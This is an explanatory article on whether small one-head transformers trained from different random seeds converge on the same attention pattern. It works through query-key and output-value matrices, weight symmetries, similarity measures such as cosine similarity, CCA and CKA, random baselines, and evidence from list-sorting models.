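# Do small transformers with one attention head learn the same attention pattern from different random seeds?

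## One attention head and what makes two patterns the same

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and makes a prediction, most often of the next symbol. Today's large language models are transformers. Their distinguishing feature is the attention head, a small group of matrices that moves information between positions in the sequence. For each input, a head computes a table of weights, called the attention pattern, that shows how much each position draws from each of the others.

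A random seed sets a model's initial weights and usually the order of its training examples. Training the same model on the same task with ten different seeds gives ten runs. The final weights almost always differ between runs, but it is less obvious whether the attention patterns do too. The simplest model for studying this is a one-head model, a transformer with one attention layer containing one head. Researchers have given conflicting answers, partly because they compare different things.

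### What the head computes

The model splits its input into tokens, which can be words, word fragments, digits or brackets. An embedding matrix, W_E, has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and that row is the token's embedding. Most models also add numbers that encode the token's position.

The head has four weight matrices of its own. Multiplying an embedding by W_Q gives the token's query, by W_K its key, and by W_V its value. The dot product of the query at one position with the key at another (multiply entry by entry, then add up) is the attention score for that pair. In a model that predicts the next token, a causal mask removes every score that would let a position draw on later ones. The softmax turns the remaining scores in each row into weights: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the row's total, so the weights are positive and sum to 1. The head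 then averages the values with those weights and multiplies the result by the output matrix W_O. A last matrix, the unembedding W_U, converts the outcome into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, write the head itself in one line, here with the mask left out:

softmax( X W_Q (X W_K)ᵀ / √d ) X W_V W_O

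X is the table of embeddings, one row per position, and d is the length of a key.

Take a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, and the input A B C. Let the embeddings be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), leave position out, and make queries and keys two numbers long. The division by √d can go too, since a smaller W_Q would have the same effect. With embeddings this plain, the rows of W_Q are the queries and the rows of W_K are the keys. Suppose training has produced these:

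| Token | Query | Key |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| B | (0, 1) | (1, −1) |
| C | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

At the third position, the score of C for A is 1·1 + 1·1 = 2. For B it is 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0, and for C itself 1·0 + 1·1 = 1. The softmax takes e² ≈ 7.39, e⁰ = 1 and e¹ ≈ 2.72, which add up to 11.11, and the weights come out at 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. At the second position the mask removes C, and B's two scores, 1 and −1, become 0.88 and 0.12. The first position has only itself. The whole pattern:

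| Position | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

Suppose that the value, output and unembedding matrices together copy tokens, so that each token raises its own score in the prediction by 3 times its attention weight. At the third position, the head then adds 2.00 to the score for A, 0.27 to B and 0.73 to C, so its contribution alone would make A the most likely next token. The model also has a direct path from C's embedding to the prediction, which bypasses the head. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that this path can carry only what the present token alone implies about the next one, because it moves nothing between positions.

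### Two matrices that describe the head

The four weight matrices never act alone. W_Q and W_K enter the computation only as a product, and so do W_V and W_O. Multiplying each pair out and attaching the embedding and unembedding gives two square tables with one row and one column per token. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, define them in the form that suits small models:

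query-key matrix = W_E W_Q W_Kᵀ W_Eᵀ

output-value matrix = W_E W_V W_O W_U

The query-key matrix contains the attention score for every pair of tokens and so settles where attention goes. The output-value matrix contains the effect of an attended token on the score of every possible prediction. In the example the output-value matrix has 3s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and the query-key matrix is:

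| Query from | Key A | Key B | Key C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1 |

In the list-sorting models of Urdshals and Urdshals, the query-key matrix makes each number attend most to slightly larger numbers, and the output-value matrix copies the number that receives the attention. Together they produce the next number in the sorted list.

To justify treating the two matrices separately, Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model once to record the attention pattern, then running it again with that pattern frozen. In the second run, the output is a linear function of the tokens, and the query-key matrix is not used. The separation also limits what a head can do. If a single head raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because attending to "keep" has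 the same effect whichever token attends to it. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in one-layer models.

In a full-sized language model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each of these tables has about 2.5 billion entries. The sorting models have a vocabulary of 52 tokens, so a researcher can view a whole table at once and compare the tables from two runs side by side.

### Why the raw weights are the wrong thing to compare

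The obvious way to compare two runs is to subtract one set of weights from the other. It fails, because very different weights can define exactly the same head. Choose any invertible matrix M with as many rows and columns as a key has entries. Replace W_Q by W_Q M and W_K by W_K M⁻ᵀ, where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse. The product of the new matrices is

(W_Q M)(W_K M⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q M M⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

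and every attention score stays as it was. In the example, let M have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). C's query changes from (1, 1) to (1, 2), and the keys of A, B and C become (0, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 1). Not one key is the same as before, yet C's scores are still 2, 0 and 1. W_V and W_O have the same freedom with a second invertible matrix. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, list the query-key case among many such symmetries in neural networks.

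In the baseline sorting model of Urdshals and Urdshals, embeddings have 96 entries and keys have 48, so W_Q and W_K contain 9,216 numbers per head. M contributes 48 × 48 = 2,304 free choices, so the weights can change along a quarter of their independent directions without changing any score.

Tran and colleagues proved the converse. If two heads give the same output on every possible input, then invertible matrices of this kind connect their weights, provided the two products have full rank, meaning the highest rank that the sizes of the matrices permit. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, reach the same description for weights near a given full-rank point, for a wider class of attention layers. Randomly initialised weights meet the rank condition in practice, as Tran and colleagues note, but trained weights may not. Urdshals and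 Urdshals tracked the ranks of the query-key and output-value matrices through training and saw them fall from their initial value of 48 as the heads specialised. Where the rank has dropped, comparing raw weights is even less reliable, because more weight changes leave the function the same when part of a query can multiply something that is always zero.

Training need not lead all runs to the same choice of M, as a result of Nguyen and Montúfar shows. Under gradient flow, the idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, the matrix W_QᵀW_Q − W_KᵀW_K keeps its starting value throughout training. Two seeds will practically always start with different values, so their runs cannot end at the same weights, however closely their patterns agree. Real training takes finite steps, and when Nguyen and Montúfar trained a language model by stochastic gradient descent, the matrix stayed only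 approximately constant, drifting more in some blocks of weights the longer training went on. We should still expect the final weights to carry a trace of the seed, but this trace has no bearing on what the head computes. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) concludes that only the products describe the head, since a measurement on W_Q or W_K alone describes one particular way of writing it down.

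Even the products contain information that doesn't affect the attention pattern. Adding the same constant to every score in a row multiplies the top and bottom of each softmax fraction by the same factor, which cancels. C's scores could be 7, 5 and 6 instead of 2, 0 and 1, and the weights would still be 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) counts one such free constant for each row, over the positions that the mask allows. A familiar source of this constant is a bias vector, a fixed set of numbers that some models add to every key. In the head described here, it shifts all the scores in a row equally and never affects the pattern. Two runs can therefore have different query-key matrices that produce the same pattern. Subtracting each row's average before comparing removes the constant. It doesn't solve a related problem that Elhage and colleagues raise, which is that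 scores in different rows are not comparable with one another and there is no clearly right way to normalise them.

The attention pattern has none of these problems. Its rows and columns stand for positions in the input, which is the same for both runs. The invertible matrices, the row constants and any rotation of the model's internal space as a whole don't affect the pattern. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) compares patterns across seeds for this reason.

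### Why a single head

Bali and colleagues studied models with many heads in each layer. The order of heads is arbitrary, so the third head of one run need not correspond to the third head of another. They therefore compared each head with all the heads in the same layer of the other run and kept the best match. But the best of many matches shows higher agreement than a typical one, even between unrelated heads. When they extended the comparison to heads in any layer, agreement rose slightly, which they attributed to the larger pool of candidates. With one head in each run, there is only one comparison to make, so choosing the best match cannot inflate the agreement.

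Several heads can also share the work. In the two-head sorting models of Urdshals and Urdshals, the heads often divided the numbers between them, each copying its own range. With other training data, one head copied and the other suppressed the copying in a way that made the model more confident in its answers. Elhage and colleagues note that a head may give a token zero weight merely because another head already attends to it. Unlike runs of a one-head model, two runs of a model with several heads might do the same thing overall even though no head in one has a counterpart in the other.

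A one-head transformer can still differ between training runs in how much of the computation its head performs, because other parts can do some of it. The direct path bypasses the head, and in many small transformers the attention layer is followed by a multilayer perceptron, which processes each position separately.

### Four things that could agree

The loosest kind of sameness is in output behaviour, where two runs give the same predictions or, looser still, reach the same accuracy. Such runs can still have different attention patterns. If we change the output-value matrix in the example so that attending to C raises the score for A by 3, just as attending to A does, the split of attention between A and C has no effect. Weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24 then give the same prediction as 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67, and a training procedure that rewards only correct predictions favours neither. Two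 runs can also have the same pattern but different outputs. If we reverse the sign of the output-value matrix, the same pattern suppresses the tokens that it used to promote.

Two heads can produce the same pattern on one input and different patterns on another, so a match on one input doesn't show that the heads are identical. The input A B C uses only six of the nine entries in the query-key matrix, since the mask removes the other three, and A's score for itself has no effect because A has nothing else to attend to. Changing A's query from (1, 0) to (−1, 1) therefore leaves the pattern for A B C the same. On the input C A, however, the same change raises A's weight on C from 0.27 to 0.73.

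Comparing query-key matrices over all token pairs shows whether two one-head models without position information have the same attention patterns on every input. They do if and only if the matrices are equal up to a constant added to each row. If a model adds a position vector to each embedding, the attention score has four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. The query-key matrix over tokens contains only the token-token term. For a task in which order matters, such as matching brackets, the other three terms may largely determine the pattern.

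The mechanism is the series of steps by which the trained model turns its input into its output. To establish it, a researcher has to intervene, for example by overwriting part of the pattern or removing an entry from the output-value matrix, and check that the output changes as it should if the proposed steps are right. Heads with the same mechanism can have somewhat different patterns. In the example, doubling C's scores to 4, 0 and 2 raises the weight on A from 0.67 to 0.87. The order of preference is unchanged, and "attend mostly to A and copy it" describes both heads. Whether the two patterns count as the same depends on the measure of distance and on how far apart unrelated patterns would be.

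### The universality hypothesis and three views

The interest in seeds comes from a broader claim called the universality hypothesis. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed it for networks that classify images: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A feature here is something in the input that part of the network responds to, such as a curve, and a circuit is a set of features with the weights that connect them. Olah and colleagues called the hypothesis speculative and their evidence anecdotal, a couple of low-level features that kept turning up in different image networks. They also warned that correlated responses are weak evidence that two features are the same, since a fur detector and a dog detector would respond to many of the same pictures.

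They thought that if the hypothesis were true in a strong form, researchers could catalogue features once and recognise them in every new model, much as chemists use the periodic table. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to study each important model separately and start again whenever one was replaced.

Six years later, the question is still open. Bali and colleagues write that nobody has systematically measured how similar the learned parts are, and their own figures vary by layer. In an eight-layer model, agreement between seeds was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* finds that pairs of image models typically share a few hundred features, and that these alone recover 89 to 98 percent of the full circuits' accuracy. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* still treats it as unclear whether a circuit found in one family of language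 models exists in another.

Comparing runs of a one-head model that differ only in their seed is about the easiest test for the hypothesis to pass, because the architecture and task are the same and there is almost no room for alternatives. Even here there are three views. The first is that different seeds lead to one attention pattern with small deviations. The second is that runs reach equal accuracy with different patterns, so the pattern depends more on the run than on the task. The third is that the runs share a computation, but their patterns differ because the same computation can take more than one form in the attention weights.

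## How agreement between training runs is measured

Suppose three runs of a one-head model receive the input 1, 2, 3, and the last rows of their attention patterns are (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The first two heads attend most to the largest number, the first more sharply than the second. The third attends most to the smallest. Some measures rate the first two runs as close and the third as far away, while others rate the first two as identical. A measure that ignores whether attention rises or falls as the numbers increase rates all three as the same.

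### Comparing the patterns themselves

The most direct measure is attention variation, the squared Frobenius distance between two attention patterns on the same input. This is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) applied it to bracket-matching models with one head per layer in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*.

variation(A, B) = ‖A − B‖²_F = Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − Bᵢⱼ)²

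Between the first and second rows, this is 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.06, and between the first and third, it is 0.6² + 0² + 0.6² = 0.72. The maximum for two rows is 2, reached when each puts all its weight on a different position. The maximum for a whole pattern therefore grows with the number of rows, so values from inputs of different lengths are not comparable. Attention variation also counts every shift of weight equally, even between two tokens that have the same effect on the prediction.

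Bali and colleagues used cosine similarity instead. They call their tables attention score matrices, but they take them after the softmax, so these are attention patterns in the usual sense. Each pattern becomes one long list of numbers, and the similarity is

cos(A, B) = Σᵢⱼ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / ( √Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ² · √Σᵢⱼ Bᵢⱼ² )

A value of 1 means the two heads have identical patterns, and 0 means they never put weight on the same position. In the example, the value is 0.95 for the first and second rows and 0.33 for the first and third. Bali and colleagues averaged this value over a set of prompts, then over all comparisons between one chosen run and the others. With 50 runs, that covers 49 of the 1,225 possible pairs, so the result shows how typical the chosen run is.

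Averaging over all pairs can hide groups of runs that learned the same pattern. If five of ten runs had the first row and the other five the third, 25 of the 45 pairs would be 0.72 apart and the other 20 would be identical. The mean distance would be 0.40, which would suggest general disorder even though the runs had learned only two distinct patterns. A histogram of the pairwise distances would show the two groups.

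A looser measure uses only the ranking of the weights. Bhalla, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model*, trained small models by reinforcement learning to sort a list by swapping neighbours. They asked how often the last attention row ranks two tokens in the same order as their values:

order agreement = 1 − (number of inverted pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

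Here n is the length of the list, and a pair is inverted when the larger number has the smaller weight. The softmax preserves the order within a row, so the same pairs are inverted whether we compare scores or weights.

| Last row | Squared distance from the first | Cosine similarity with the first | Order agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.06 | 0.95 | 100% |
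| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0% |

A nearly flat row such as (0.32, 0.33, 0.35) would also score 100 percent. Order agreement also compares each run with a hypothesis about the task, not with other runs. A list of six numbers has 15 pairs, and the wider models of Bhalla and colleagues inverted about two of them on average. Two such models could disagree with each other on four pairs if they inverted different ones.

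A bigger difficulty is that two heads can do the same job with their attention weights running in opposite directions. A later layer that has to decide whether the list is already sorted can check that the weights rise from left to right in the first run, or that they fall in the third. Changing the sign of some of the later layer's own weights is enough to switch between these checks, yet the two runs have the largest distance in the table and opposite order agreement. This matters for sorting by swaps because Bhalla and colleagues describe the chosen swap as usually falling at the "most positive or most negative" gap between neighbouring attention weights. A perfect head and a perfectly reversed one would average 50 percent order agreement, the same score as random orderings.

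One fix is to use the larger of the order agreement and 100 percent minus the order agreement, but this raises the score expected by chance. For six numbers in random order, the average rises from 50 percent to about 64 percent, so results should be compared with 64 percent instead.

### Comparing the weights behind the pattern

Unlike the measures so far, the query-key matrix doesn't depend on a choice of input, because it contains the scores for all pairs of tokens. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained a one-head model 151 times to name the largest of four numbers and compared these matrices through their singular value decomposition. The decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of terms, each the product of a column with one number per query token, a row with one number per key token, and a singular value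 that gives the term's size. If one singular value is far larger than the rest, a single column and row describe nearly the whole matrix.

Two heads can have the same singular values but different attention patterns. Reversing the sign of the row turns a preference for large numbers into a preference for small ones without changing any singular value. Gross and colleagues therefore also checked the column and row in all their runs, and reported each property as a mean and standard deviation. These summaries are compact, but one unusual run among 151 would barely change them.

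Comparing query-key matrices can also overstate how much two runs differ, because very different attention scores can produce nearly the same attention pattern. When one of two tokens leads by 5 in attention score, it receives 99.3 percent of the weight, and doubling the lead to 10 adds less than one percentage point.

In the smallest models, two numbers can replace the whole matrix. Elimadi (2026), in *What Transformers Learn When They Solve MAJORITY*, trained a one-head model to tell whether a string contains more 1s than 0s, with no position information and an embedding of just one number per token. W_Q and W_K are then single numbers as well. Write w for their product, and e₀ and e₁ for the two embeddings:

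s_same = w·e₀², s_diff = w·e₀·e₁, Δ = s_same − s_diff

Each run is described by two numbers, the attention score of a 0 for another 0 and its score for a 1. Let Δ be the first score minus the second. In the row of a 0, every 0 receives e^Δ times the weight of every 1 (e here is the constant 2.718, not an embedding), so the row is uniform when Δ = 0. Elimadi could plot each run as a point in a plane, with the two scores as coordinates, and see whether ten runs formed a cluster.

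The pair (s_same, s_diff) determines the whole attention pattern as long as s_same isn't zero, because the score of a 1 for another 1 is s_diff²/s_same. Reporting only the gap Δ loses information. For example, runs at (0.5, −0.5) and (2, 1) both have Δ = 1, so their 0s attend in the same way. The score of a 1 for another 1 is also 0.5 in both runs, but its score for a 0 is −0.5 in the first run and 1 in the second, so 1s attend more to other 1s in the first run and more to 0s in the second.

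### Comparing activations

Some researchers compare the activations (the internal numbers computed for each input) that a head helps produce, rather than where the head attends. They record these in a table X for one run and Y for the other, with one row per input, and shift each column to average zero. The same column doesn't represent the same thing in X and Y, so the comparison has to allow for a change of coordinates.

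Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that rise and fall together as closely as possible:

ρ₁ = max over a and b of corr(Xa, Yb)

It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and researchers usually report the average correlation. Any invertible linear change of coordinates leaves the result the same. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, applied it to three runs of a one-layer transformer, after reducing each run's 64-dimensional activations to the three dimensions that the task needed. The average correlation was about 0.99, even though the three-dimensional spaces overlapped by only 0.02 to 0.04, where 1 means identical. Two unrelated three-dimensional spaces in 64 dimensions would overlap by about 3/64, or 0.05, so the runs had encoded the same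 information in arbitrary directions that depended on the seed.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) gives directions with little variance the same weight as directions with a lot. With too few inputs, it also finds perfect correlation in pure noise. This happens when the number of linearly independent activation columns, after centring, reaches its maximum of one less than the number of inputs. Schiffman reduced the activations to three dimensions first, which guards against this false correlation.

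Centred kernel alignment (CKA) takes size into account. Its linear form is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖²_F / ( ‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F )

Linear CKA measures whether inputs with similar activations in one run also have similar activations in the other. Rotating the activations or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change the score, but stretching them in one direction does. Suppose that two activations vary equally and independently in one run, and that the other run has the same two with the second multiplied by 10. CCA gives the maximum score of 1, while linear CKA gives about 0.71. Bali and colleagues warn that CKA can understate similarity for this reason, and that both methods can mislead.

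Neither method shows which tokens a head attends to. Two heads that attend to different tokens produce the same activations if those tokens carry the same information. Scores on different measures also have no common scale. Bali and colleagues report that the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, is more stable across seeds than the attention heads. They measured the stream with a nonlinear version of CKA and the heads with the cosine similarity of their attention patterns, so the size of the difference in stability has no clear meaning.

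### What unrelated patterns would score

Whether a distance of 0.06 is small depends on the baseline, and one possible baseline is the average distance between two random rows. If every possible row of three weights is equally likely, the average squared distance between two rows is 0.33. The first two runs in the example are far closer than that. The mirrored pair, at 0.72, is more than twice as far apart as the random average, so a distance well above the baseline can also be a sign of structure.

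Wen and colleagues generated random tables with rows that sum to 1 and found an average variation of 2.85, against 2.20 to 2.27 between runs of their standard bracket-matching models. The random average depends heavily on how one draws the tables. For a 16-token input, the length they used, drawing all possible rows with equal probability gives an average of 1.76 if every position can attend to every other, and 3.00 under a causal mask, because the early rows must then divide the same total weight among fewer positions. A random baseline should use the same mask as the models.

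A causal mask raises the cosine similarity between attention patterns even when the heads are unrelated. The first position can attend only to itself, so the first row is (1, 0, 0) in every run. Adding this row to the mirrored pair raises their similarity from 0.33 to 0.77, although the heads are no more alike. The effect weakens as the input grows. Two unrelated causal patterns in which every possible row is equally likely have a similarity of about 0.79 at 5 tokens and 0.64 at 50. Bali and colleagues saw the similarity between seeds fall over the same range of lengths and attributed this to more variable interactions between tokens. Similarity would fall somewhat even between unrelated heads, and they give no random baseline that would separate the two effects.

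Uniform attention, which puts equal weight on every permitted position, is a useful second reference. In the example, the second row is 0.047 from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so it is closer to uniform attention than to the first row. Two heads that have hardly learned to select anything will both be close to uniform, so they will seem to agree. Uniform attention can also be a real solution. Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can generate correctly matched brackets with it. The distance from uniform attention shows how selective a head is, but the researcher still has to find out whether the task required selection.

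Comparing untrained models shows how much agreement comes from the architecture before any learning. Small starting weights keep all the attention scores near zero, so the patterns begin close to uniform and two untrained models may agree almost perfectly. Their agreement can then fall during training as the heads learn different patterns. High agreement at the end is much better evidence of convergence if both patterns have also changed a lot since the start of training.

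### What a number of seeds can show

Suppose that a fraction p of all seeds leads to a certain pattern. The probability that n independent runs all show it is pⁿ. The one-sided 95 percent lower bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5 percent:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

If every run learns the same attention pattern, the number of runs sets a lower bound, at 95 percent confidence, on the share of all seeds that would learn it. The bound is about 37 percent for three runs, the number in Schiffman's comparison; 74 percent for ten, the number in each of Elimadi's training conditions; and 98 percent for 151, the number in Gross and colleagues' study. Perfect agreement among three runs is therefore compatible with most seeds learning a different pattern. A pattern that one seed in five produces would be absent from three runs about half the time, and from ten runs about one time in nine.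 If one run of ten disagrees, the bound drops from 74 to 61 percent.

The formula assumes that the researcher described the pattern before looking at the runs. More often, the description comes from studying one of them, and that run can't count as a test. Three runs then provide two tests and a bound of 22 percent, while ten provide nine tests and a bound of 72 percent. Gross and colleagues developed their explanation on one model and then checked it on all 151, so excluding that model barely changes the bound. Comparing runs in pairs doesn't increase the sample size. The 40 initialisations of Wen and colleagues form 780 pairs, but each run appears in 39 of them.

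Computing time is rarely a good reason to stop at three runs when the models are this small. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes several thousand runs of a three-layer transformer with one head per layer. Each run took a few minutes, and the whole set took a few hours on eight GPUs. Thousands of runs can show how often training reaches each of several solutions, while ten can show little more than that a second solution exists.

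### Which runs, which inputs and which source of variation

It is reasonable to leave out models that never learned the task, since they have no solution to compare, but this narrows the claim to agreement among successful runs. Bhalla and colleagues faced this choice for lists of eight numbers, where only 37.4 percent of the models with embedding dimensions above 16 reached perfect accuracy. Order agreement levelled off at 78 percent among the accurate models and averaged 57 percent among the others, so including the failures would have made agreement look much weaker. The selection may also create some of the agreement, because if a model needs the pattern to succeed, models without it will fail and be excluded.

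Dropping runs also shrinks the sample. If five of ten runs fail and the other five agree, the lower bound is 55 percent, and it applies only to successful runs. Readers can judge the exclusions if the researcher reports how many runs began, what accuracy counted as success and what the failures looked like. Elimadi plotted all ten, including those trained with saturated attention, a variant that divides the weight equally among the highest-scoring positions. Half of the saturated-attention runs failed when trained on strings of odd length, and the failures were scattered across the plane.

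The choice of inputs can change the result as much as the choice of runs. Wen and colleagues report their main figures for a single string of brackets, chosen because it contains every bracket type at every depth, and give other strings in an appendix. Bali and colleagues used 100 varied prompts. For small tasks, a researcher can often test every possible input instead of a sample, since six numbers have only 720 possible orders. The inputs should be the same for every run. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* used one fixed evaluation batch for its thousands of runs, so differences in the inputs could not be mistaken for differences between seeds.

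A test of whether attention patterns are the same across seeds must also keep everything else fixed between runs. Wen and colleagues illustrate the variety of bracket-matching patterns with two models that had the same embedding but different learning rates. The learning rate could explain the difference between those two models, so the effect of the seed has to be judged from their average over 40 initialisations. Elimadi changed the optimiser and the training data in separate experiments, with ten seeds for each condition, so their effects can be distinguished.

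A seed usually determines both the starting weights and the data order, so changing only the seed changes both. With separate random number generators for the weights and the data, a researcher can vary either one while keeping the other fixed.

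## The case for convergence: sorting with one head

The clearest evidence that different seeds lead to one attention pattern comes from list sorting. Between 2023 and 2026, at least four groups trained small transformers to write out a list of numbers in order, and all four described the same behavior in a head. From the number the model has just written, the head attends to the larger numbers in the list, most strongly to the one closest in value, and copies what it attends to. This next-larger pattern appeared under quite different training recipes, but most of the groups examined very few runs.

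### Sorting one number at a time

In the usual version of the task, the model receives a shuffled list without repeats, then a separator token, then the sorted list. It learns to predict each number in the sorted part from everything before it. Sorting then comes down to one repeated step, which is to find the smallest number in the list that is larger than the current one. (The models of Bhalla and colleagues sorted by choosing neighbours to swap, which is a different task.)

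Take the list 7, 3, 12, 5. Suppose that training has produced a simple query-key matrix: if the current number is t, a larger number k has the score −(k − t), and every other token has −100. In the separator's row, let each number k have the score −k. Once the model has written 3, the scores for 5, 7 and 12 are −2, −4 and −9, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.88, 0.12 and less than 0.01. The output-value matrix copies, so 5 gets the highest score in the prediction and the model writes 5. The other steps work in the same way (weights rounded):

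| Current token | Weight on 3 | Weight on 5 | Weight on 7 | Weight on 12 | Next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 7 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 12 |

The numbers already written stay in the context, but they never interfere, because none of them is larger than the current number.

Close numbers are harder for this head. In the row for 3, the right answer's attention score is 2 higher than the next-highest score, because 5 and 7 are 2 apart. If the list were 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, the difference would be only 1, and the weight on the right answer would fall to 0.64. A matrix whose scores fell more steeply would separate close numbers better.

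### Three groups with one-head models

In January 2023, Bagiński and Kolly described the pattern in *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists*, an entry for a research sprint. They trained a one-layer transformer without a multilayer perceptron. The pattern was clearest with one head, and models with more heads developed more complex algorithms.

Bagiński and Kolly also trained models with no attention layer, which can use only the current number to predict the next one. With ten different numbers between 0 and 50, their best guess is always the current number plus one, which is right only about 20 percent of the time. An attention-only model can't sort accurately without its head, so all accurate runs must at least use it.

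In the same month, Qi and Zhong (2023) trained one-head models at a four-day bootcamp. The models had 56-number embeddings and about 15,000 parameters, and did not normalise activations. In one of three experiments, the model correctly sorted all 3,003 possible combinations of ten different numbers from 0 to 14. Its two matrices had the expected form. In the query-key matrix, each number's scores were high only for larger numbers, and tended to be higher for closer ones. In the output-value matrix, each number raised its own score most. A number's position in the shuffled list hardly affected its score.

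The query-key matrix departed from the ideal in one place. The head scored the current number higher than numbers 6 or more above it, although it should ignore the current number. Ten numbers from a range of 15 leave out only five, so the next number is never more than 6 above the current one, and scores for larger gaps don't matter. A gap of exactly 6 occurs in only nine of the 3,003 combinations. The list with the highest loss, 0 followed by 6 to 14, was one of these nine. Training seems to have shaped the matrix only for gaps that were common in the data. Two runs could therefore differ on rare gaps and still sort nearly every list.

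Urdshals and Urdshals found the pattern again in the set-up described earlier, with ten different numbers from 0 to 50 and layer normalisation, which rescales the activations. They also followed the one-head model through training. It reached full accuracy around step 100, and by then the next-larger pattern and the copying were both visible in its weights.

Around step 1,000, the model changed again while its accuracy stayed the same. The ranks of the two matrices fell, and stripes parallel to the diagonal appeared in the output-value matrix. Along a stripe, attending to 20 affects the score for 22 about as much as attending to 30 affects the score for 32. Urdshals and Urdshals also recorded a slight drop in the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity that is lower when the weights can vary more before the loss rises. Runs stopped at steps 500 and 5,000 would both sort perfectly,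 but their output-value matrices would differ. Researchers comparing seeds have to use runs at the same stage of training, or they will mistake this later change for an effect of the seed.

### The same head with a different task format

Qi and Zhong's other two experiments allowed repeated numbers, and the simple pattern no longer held. They gave one model a causal mask, as before, and the other a bidirectional mask, which lets every position attend to every other. They tested both models on random lists and on harder lists that tended to contain only a few different values.

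| Task | Mask | Final loss | Lists sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten different numbers, 0 to 14 | Causal | 0.0006 | All 3,003 combinations |
| One to ten numbers, 0 to 9, repeats allowed | Bidirectional | 0.0003 | All in first tests; two failures in a further million |
| Ten numbers, 0 to 9, repeats allowed | Causal | 0.015 | 98.6% of random lists, 96.8% of hard ones |

The bidirectional model writes the whole sorted list at once, each number at its own position. The input token at the position where it must write the third sorted number is whatever number was third in the shuffled list. Attending to numbers larger than the current one doesn't help there. The head instead learned to spread its attention almost evenly over the numbers, and the output-value matrix did the sorting.

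For a list a₀, a₁, …, the score for each candidate x at place k, counting from 0, is approximately

f_k(x) = Σᵢ min(0, aᵢ − x) + (k + 0.5)x

and the model writes the x with the highest score. To see why this sorts the list, raise x by one. Every list entry at or below the old x lowers the sum by 1, while the last term adds k + 0.5. The score therefore rises as long as no more than k entries are at or below x, and falls as soon as k + 1 entries are. Its peak is at the number that belongs in place k, even if that number occurs several times.

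For the list 5, 2, 5:

| Candidate x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Highest at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −6 | |
| Place 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −3 | 2 |
| Place 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Place 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 6.5 | 8 | 9.5 | 9 | 5 |

The output is 2, 5, 5. Each part of the formula corresponds to something Qi and Zhong could see in the weights. Apart from a constant and a multiple of x, attending to a number a adds min(0, a − x) to the score of each candidate x, and even attention sums these contributions with equal weight. Attending to the start token favours larger candidates, and the attention it received grew almost linearly with the place k. Together these supply the last term. Only the ratio between the weight on the start token and the weight on each number matters, because multiplying all the scores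 by the same positive factor doesn't change which is highest. The same ratio works for a list of any length.

The head attended evenly to the numbers, with two exceptions. It attended less to 9 than to the others, which has little effect on the model's performance because min(0, 9 − x) is 0 for every candidate up to 9. At the first position, it attended more to small numbers.

This head would look almost untrained if you saw only its attention pattern. Most of what the model learned is in the output-value matrix and in the share of attention that goes to the start token.

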